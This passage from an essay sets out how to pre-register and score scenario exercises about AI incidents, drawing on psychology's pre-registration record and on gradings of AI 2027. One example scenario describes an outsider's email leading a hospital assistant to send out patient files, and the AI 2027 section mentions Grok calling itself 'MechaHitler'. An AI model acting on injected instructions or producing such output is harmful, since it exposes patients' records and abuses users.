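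Someone who keeps one list of commitments can keep a second under another name. The organisation therefore has to announce its list before making the first entry, and readers should ignore any commitment that isn't on it. This works for a hospital, a company or a government institute because each has a reputation to protect. It works badly for anonymous accounts. If one first appears after an incident and presents a single perfect prediction, readers should give it no credit, however good its timestamp. The scoring rules determine how to treat a promised file that is never opened.

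### What a timestamp cannot show

A timestamp doesn't prove who wrote a file, since anyone who gets hold of a colleague's scenarios can timestamp them. The organisers can digitally sign the file before timestamping it. The signature ties the file to whoever held the signing key, although the signer may still have copied the text. A timestamp also doesn't prove that the file is complete or that its ideas were new on that date.

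A dated record also can't show whether anyone read it or acted on it. In one Newport game, the commander of the American side sent a carrier to make a surprise strike on Tokyo. The college's research director, Captain van Auken, included the idea in his notes on the games. In April 1942, American bombers took off from a carrier and bombed Tokyo. Friedman says it is impossible to tell whether the game had any later consequences.

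The evidence is better for a game from 1933. The U.S. Navy then planned to send its fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. In the game, most of the American battleships reached the far side with underwater damage and nowhere to repair it, while the Japanese could return to their home dockyards. Van Auken's report went to the head of the Navy, and the plan changed to an island-by-island advance. Friedman can connect the game to this change because the report and the war plans survive along with the record of the game.

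## Fixing the scoring rules before the incidents arrive

A dated archive proves what the participants wrote, but the organisers can still choose how to score it after they know what happened. Suppose that, of the hospital's four incidents up to March 2026, only the mass cancellation made patients miss treatment. If the organisers accept partial matches, the participants foresaw 25% of all four incidents, or 100% of those in which patients missed treatment. If the organisers accept only full matches, the participants foresaw none. Each is a reasonable way to score the same forty scenarios. The organisers could also pick a more generous judge.

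Analysts can get different results from the same data without anyone being dishonest. The review *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science* (Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that gave 29 teams of analysts the same data and the same question, and their results varied substantially. An organiser who already knows the incidents and can choose among so many defensible methods will probably find one that makes the exercise look successful.

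Pre-registration means publishing or depositing the rules of a test before anyone can know its results. If the hospital had deposited its rules in March 2025, it would have had to report one of the three percentages, or explain publicly why it switched to another.

### What pre-registration has achieved in psychology

Psychologists have tried fixing the rules in advance on a large scale through pre-registration, in which a researcher deposits the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. Pre-registration was extremely rare in psychology before 2011, according to Willroth and Atherton (2024), and spread while researchers were finding that many published results did not hold up when others repeated the studies. In a stricter version, called a registered report, a journal reviews the plan beforehand and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

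If pre-registration stops researchers from adjusting their hypotheses and analyses to fit the data, pre-registered studies should report fewer results that support a hypothesis. To test this, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar studies without pre-registration. They also summarise earlier comparisons by Schäfer and Schwarz, Scheel and colleagues, and Toth and colleagues.

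| Comparison | What it counted as pre-registered | Positive results with pre-registration | Positive results without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary pre-registration only | 69% | 68% |

Registered reports seem to make a large difference and ordinary pre-registration little or none. The four teams counted results in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable, and researchers who choose to pre-register may be more careful to begin with. But parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy, shows the same pattern for registered reports. Parapsychologists used an early form of them long before mainstream psychologists did, and Wiseman and Watt (2026) note in *Study preregistration* that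 these reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

Ordinary pre-registration was associated with better planning. In the comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, 55% of the pre-registered studies had calculated how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others, and their median sample was 216 people, compared with 116.

Pre-registration may have a weak effect on results partly because researchers often depart from their plans without telling the reader. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined studies that had earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Of the 27 they could check, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed change, most often in the analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

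This count is probably too low. When a plan was too vague to tell whether the study had departed from it, Claesen and colleagues recorded no departure. They also left out 11 plans. Seven lacked basic details such as a sample size or an analysis, and for the other four they could not establish which document was the final plan.

Researchers in other fields also depart from their pre-registered plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that 15 of 92 published papers from pre-registered brain-wave research kept fully to their plans. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that 80 of 134 pre-registered articles that stated a hypothesis had not included one in the original registration. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) found that 52% of pre-registered psychology studies left out hypotheses they had registered.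 An organiser who quietly leaves false alarms out of a backtest is doing much the same thing.

This suggests that depositing a document achieves little if nobody compares it with the final report. In a registered report, an outsider also reviews the plan before the data exist, and everyone commits to publishing the result. A backtest can copy both practices. Detailed forms also help. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a study of 300 psychology papers, found that more comprehensive templates typically produced plans that another researcher could carry out. The question "How many patients must an incident affect?" is harder to answer vaguely than a request for "criteria".

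### A scoring protocol

Suppose the hospital holds a second exercise in November 2026 and wants to score its forty scenarios against the events of 2027. Before 1 January 2027, it deposits a timestamped document that settles eight points. The dates and numbers are examples.

1. *Which incidents count.* The document names the sources and sets a bar for severity. The hospital will count any event in its own incident log, or in the AI Incident Database under scheduling assistants at hospitals, in which at least ten patients lost an appointment or an outsider saw a patient's records. A number is better than "serious", which people can stretch afterwards. Someone who hasn't read the scenarios compiles the list, so that no event gets in because it resembles one of them.
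2. *The scoring period.* The harm must begin in 2027, and the scorers will accept records that appear up to 30 June 2028, because databases often add incidents months late. In 2018 the team behind the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The team graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Organisers who want credit for being early can set a second, longer period now and report both results.
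3. *The matching rule.* The document defines what counts as the same actor, route, target, harm and date, and how many of these five a match needs. It also includes a few past incidents with the marks filled in, so that judges can see how literally to read a scenario. Those incidents can't be part of the test.
4. *The version of the record.* Judges use the accounts that are public on 30 June 2028, and the hospital saves copies. An independent investigation outranks a company's statement, which outranks a news story. If two accounts of equal rank conflict on an attribute, the judge marks it "unknown". Without such a rule, a scenario about the attack on Hugging Face could be a full match in July 2026 and a partial one in August.
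5. *The baseline.* The hospital draws forty scenarios at random from the hospital-related entries in a public risk list, as the list stood in November 2026, and rewrites them in the same format as its own. It could add a second baseline that simply repeats the incidents of 2026.
6. *The judges.* Two people who took no part in the exercise mark the scenarios separately and file their marks before discussing any differences. A third person settles what they can't agree on. The hospital reports how often the first two disagreed.
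7. *The summary score.* The main result is the number of incidents that the exercise's scenarios matched, minus the number that the baseline matched. The hospital also reports the share of scenarios and the share of incidents matched for each list, and commits to publishing all of this whatever it shows.
8. *Unclear cases.* In the main result, "unknown" earns no credit. The scorers then repeat the calculation with every "unknown" changed to "same" and report both figures. If the hospital fails to open a sealed file on the promised date, every scenario in that file counts as a false alarm.

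Before 1 January, someone outside the hospital should read the document and try to score an invented incident with it. If two readers score it differently, the rules need more work.

Some unclear cases will remain, even with careful wording. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions and later determine the answers. Based on an expert's check of 100 of the system's 1,499 questions, the researchers estimate that scorers would have to cancel about 4% of the questions because they had no valid answer, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus.

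Bosse and colleagues had three copies of one AI agent answer each question. Two copies had identical instructions and disagreed on 70 questions. Each of them disagreed with the third copy, which had different instructions, on 100 or more. Judges with the same background may likewise agree because they make the same mistakes, so the hospital would do better to pair a nurse with a software engineer than to use two nurses.

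### Scoring probabilities

If the participants attach a probability to each scenario, the scorers can average the Brier score over all the scenarios:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *n* is the number of scenarios, *p* is the probability given to a scenario, and *o* is 1 if an incident matched it and 0 if none did. A perfect score is 0.

In this invented example, the baseline is a forecaster who gives every scenario 25%.

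| Scenario for 2027 | Probability given | Did an incident match? | Squared difference | Squared difference at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update leads the assistant to cancel valid appointments | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.5625 |
| The assistant books two patients into one slot | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| An outsider's email gets it to send out patient files | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| It sends patients the wrong instructions before surgery | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.5625 |
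| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.125 | 0.3125 |

The exercise beats the baseline, mostly because it gave the first scenario a 70% probability. Four scenarios are far too few to show that this was skill.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest one, by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a participant thinks a scenario has a 30% chance of happening, and she is right about the chance. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If she says 10% to look cautious, it is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.25. In general, the expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the gap between what she thinks and what she says.

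Like Finley's accuracy rate, the Brier score looks deceptively good when most of the events never happen. If one of forty scenarios comes true, a person who gave every scenario 0% scores 0.025, which seems close to perfect. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline. Participants also need to know that they are forecasting a match under the rule, because otherwise people could argue over whether a partial match counts.

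### Hiding the method or the event

Blinding means withholding from judges any information that could bias them. Organisers can't hide the outcome of a famous incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, from qualified judges.

The organisers can, however, hide which method wrote each scenario. Someone who is not a judge removes names and labels from the exercise's forty scenarios and the baseline's forty, puts all eighty in the same format, and shuffles them together. Judges will still be too generous because they know the outcome, but about equally to both sets, so much of the error cancels in the comparison.

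Judges may be able to tell where a scenario came from by its style, for example if the hospital's staff mention ward numbers and the public risk list uses words like "stakeholders". Once the judges finish marking, the organisers can ask them to guess the source of each of the 80 scenarios. A judge who can't tell should get about 40 right, and has only about a 2% chance of getting 50 or more.

When an incident is obscure, the organisers can find judges who have not heard of it. They give the judges the archived scenarios and short descriptions of five events, one real and four invented, without saying which is real. The judges pick the event that the scenarios point to most clearly. If the scenarios contain no useful information, the judges will be right about one time in five.

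Over 20 incidents, a judge who guesses will pick correctly 4 times on average, and 9 or more times about 1% of the time. If the scenarios are good enough for the judge to be right half the time, the judge will get 9 or more correct about 75% of the time. A long or vague list of scenarios doesn't improve the score, because it fits the decoys as well as the real event. For example, "The assistant harms patients" would not help a judge choose between them.

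The test depends on good decoys. Real incidents tend to have untidy details, such as 213 affected patients or a technician on leave, while invented ones often have round numbers and a neat cause. If judges can spot the real event from the writing, they will score well even with a worthless list of scenarios. Suppose bad decoys let them pick correctly 40% of the time without help from the list. They would then get 9 or more right in about 40% of tests, and only a score of 14 or more would have less than a 1% chance of occurring.

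To check whether judges can spot the real event without the scenarios, the organisers give a separate group of judges only the five descriptions, one of the real event and four of decoys. If this group picks the real event much more than 20% of the time, the organisers need to rewrite the decoys before the main test, or the scorers have to use the group's success rate as the chance level.

Decoys can also make a good method look bad. If the decoy writer has read the scenarios, the decoys may borrow from them and draw judges away from the real event. A decoy may also be so similar to the real event that no reasonable scenario could distinguish them. So the writer should see the real incident but not the scenarios, and should follow written instructions, for example that every decoy must involve the same kind of hospital and assistant but a different route to harm. Any judge who recognises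 the real event should leave the panel for that incident.

### How the writers of AI 2027 graded themselves

The AI Futures Project's grading of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 satisfies part of this protocol. The scenario gave dates and numbers, so the graders could look up many of the answers. For example, it predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It also predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

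One review of an AI scenario calculated a pace of progress for each of 15 numerical predictions, where 100% means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. Averaging the figures by category gave between 58% and 66%, which the reviewers reported as roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The reviewers preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less central than other signs of AI progress.

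That is a sensible reason, the choice lowered their score, and they printed the other figures in a footnote. But they explained the choice in the same post as the results, so a reader can't tell whether they would have made the same choice if it had raised the score. They could have removed this doubt by writing one sentence in April 2025 about how to combine the figures.

Several other choices came after the events too:

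- METR measures the length of the coding tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time. This grew at 104% of the predicted pace if the prediction is a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at 66% if it is the graph they shared, which contained an error.
- The authors' overestimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025 left that prediction with a score of 17%. In the comments on a post by the blog Second Thoughts (2026), Eli Lifland wrote that he had not been sure how best to handle this in the calculations. The blogger had misunderstood the figure and corrected the post.
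- The scenario said that 2025 would bring no AI behaviour as extreme as some incidents of 2023 and 2024, unless users had prompted it. That year xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked. The authors called it unclear how far this should count.
- One passage, about companies writing down rules for their models' behaviour, was already true when AI 2027 came out. The authors admitted that it was "an easy one", but they had no baseline that would have shown how many others were easy.

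The date of grading also mattered. Company valuations were growing at 44% of the predicted pace when the authors graded them. A few months later, Lifland told readers of Second Thoughts that valuations were about on trend.

Other people have graded the same scenario and used different measures:

| Grader | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Pace, averaged by category | Roughly 65% |
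| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Pace, averaged over 15 predictions | Mean 75%, median 84% |
| *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) | Delay, as of September 2025 | Roughly one month |
| *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) | Share of 53 predictions that are confirmed, ahead or on track | 51% (27 of 53) |

A delay of one month sounds much better than a pace of 65%, partly because the units differ. AI 2027 came out in early April 2025. If events it placed in August had happened by the end of September, they took six months instead of five, a pace of about 83%. At a pace of 65%, reality would be about three months behind the scenario by the end of December.

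The tracker's maintainer has no connection with the authors and describes the 51% as "directionally in line" with their 65%. But the two figures measure different things. If every prediction had come true at 65% of the expected pace, all would be late and none on track. The maintainer also uses the authors' grading as a reference point, so the tracker is not a fully independent check.

The tracker's 51% depends on how it counts unclear cases. Of the 53 predictions, 14 are confirmed, 3 are ahead, 10 are on track, 4 are behind, 13 are "emerging" and 9 are not yet testable. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%. Excluding the 9 not yet testable gives 61%, and also excluding the 13 "emerging" ones gives 87%. The maintainer publishes all six counts, so readers can calculate these figures. AI agents gather the evidence every week, and the maintainer approves each change of status by hand.

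In 2025, the forecasting company FutureSearch concluded that superhuman AI programmers would take longer to arrive than AI 2027 predicted. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality (FutureSearch, 2026). Praise from a sceptic is more convincing than praise from a supporter, but this is still an overall impression from someone who knew the outcome.

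### Saying in advance what would change a verdict

The outside reader who graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" after two years also stated what evidence would change each verdict, which the AI 2027 graders did not do.

The only prediction graded "wrong" was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. In mid-2026 the grader put the best open-source models three to six months behind the American companies' models. The verdict will return to "open" if the gap grows beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. A reader who thought the prediction was a miss, but not a clear one, could dispute this stated condition instead of the grader's impression.

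The grader read each ambiguous claim as a careful reader would have understood it in 2024. This is a good rule, but the grader applied it in 2026 and acknowledged that it decided this verdict. On a narrower reading, that the very best models would stay in company hands, Aschenbrenner was right. He could have settled this in 2024 by writing down how far behind open-source models would have to be for his claim to hold. The grader's conditions also came two years after the essay, so they protect only later verdicts from hindsight.

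*How did Leopold do?* (2026), an earlier evaluation without such conditions, called AI revenue his clearest miss because he had predicted a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. A reader objected that being wrong by less than a factor of two was not that bad, and the author agreed that the rating seemed harsh and softened the wording. If the author had decided beforehand that anything below, say, 70% of the predicted figure was a miss, the rating would not have needed discussion.

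### Objections

Critics can fairly say that there are too few incidents, especially for the Brier score. If a scenario really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores better than one of 60% by only 0.01 on average, and it takes roughly 660 independent scenarios to detect that difference reliably. The test with decoys needs fewer incidents, but four are still too few. A method that leads judges to the right event half the time would get three or more out of four only 31% of the time.

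Shared rules allow organisations to combine their results. If ten hospitals deposit the same protocol and each has four incidents, they can score forty incidents together. Guessing would produce 15 or more correct picks less than 1% of the time, while a method that is right half the time would do so about 96% of the time. If each hospital wrote its own rules after its incidents, nobody could combine the results.

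Rules written early may also miss what turns out to matter. The hospital's severity criteria cover lost appointments and exposed records, but the worst event of 2027 might be the assistant telling dozens of patients to stop taking their medication. The report would still need to include this. The hospital can describe it in a separate section and say which scenarios came close to describing it, without adding it to the main score.

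The scorers can change a rule that turns out to be wrong, as long as they disclose the change, which takes only a sentence, and give the result both ways. In their comparison of 193 pairs of studies, van den Akker and colleagues realised that one of their planned calculations was unfair because it included predictions that there would be no effect. They left those predictions out, explained why, and also reported the result of the original plan, which was almost the same. In one of the studies that Claesen and colleagues checked, the researchers disclosed that they had tested 81 children instead of the planned 80.

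Participants who know the rule may write scenarios to suit it. This is partly welcome, because a rule that rewards a specific actor and route encourages people to name them. But participants may also fill the list with safe predictions and leave out unlikely disasters, which are often the reason for the exercise. Comparing the list with the baseline removes most of the reward for safe predictions, since a generic list contains them too. The organisers can also keep the baseline scenarios sealed until the exercise ends, so that participants cannot tailor their own scenarios to beat them. Participants can include unlikely disasters at a low probability, and the Brier score will hardly penalise them if those disasters don't happen.

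The final worry is how long the marking takes. An expert checking answers for Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes per question, with help from AI. If a judge spent that long on each pairing of 80 scenarios with four incidents, the marking would take 69 hours. But a judge who reads the list once for each incident can quickly rule out most scenarios. If five per incident need careful marking, each judge spends a little over four hours on those, plus the time to read the lists. Bosse and colleagues estimate that their AI agents gave wrong answers to about 5% of questions, so AI could do the first pass, with people checking a random sample of its rejections. Small organisations can reduce the work further by copying another organisation's protocol and changing only the incident sources and the severity threshold.
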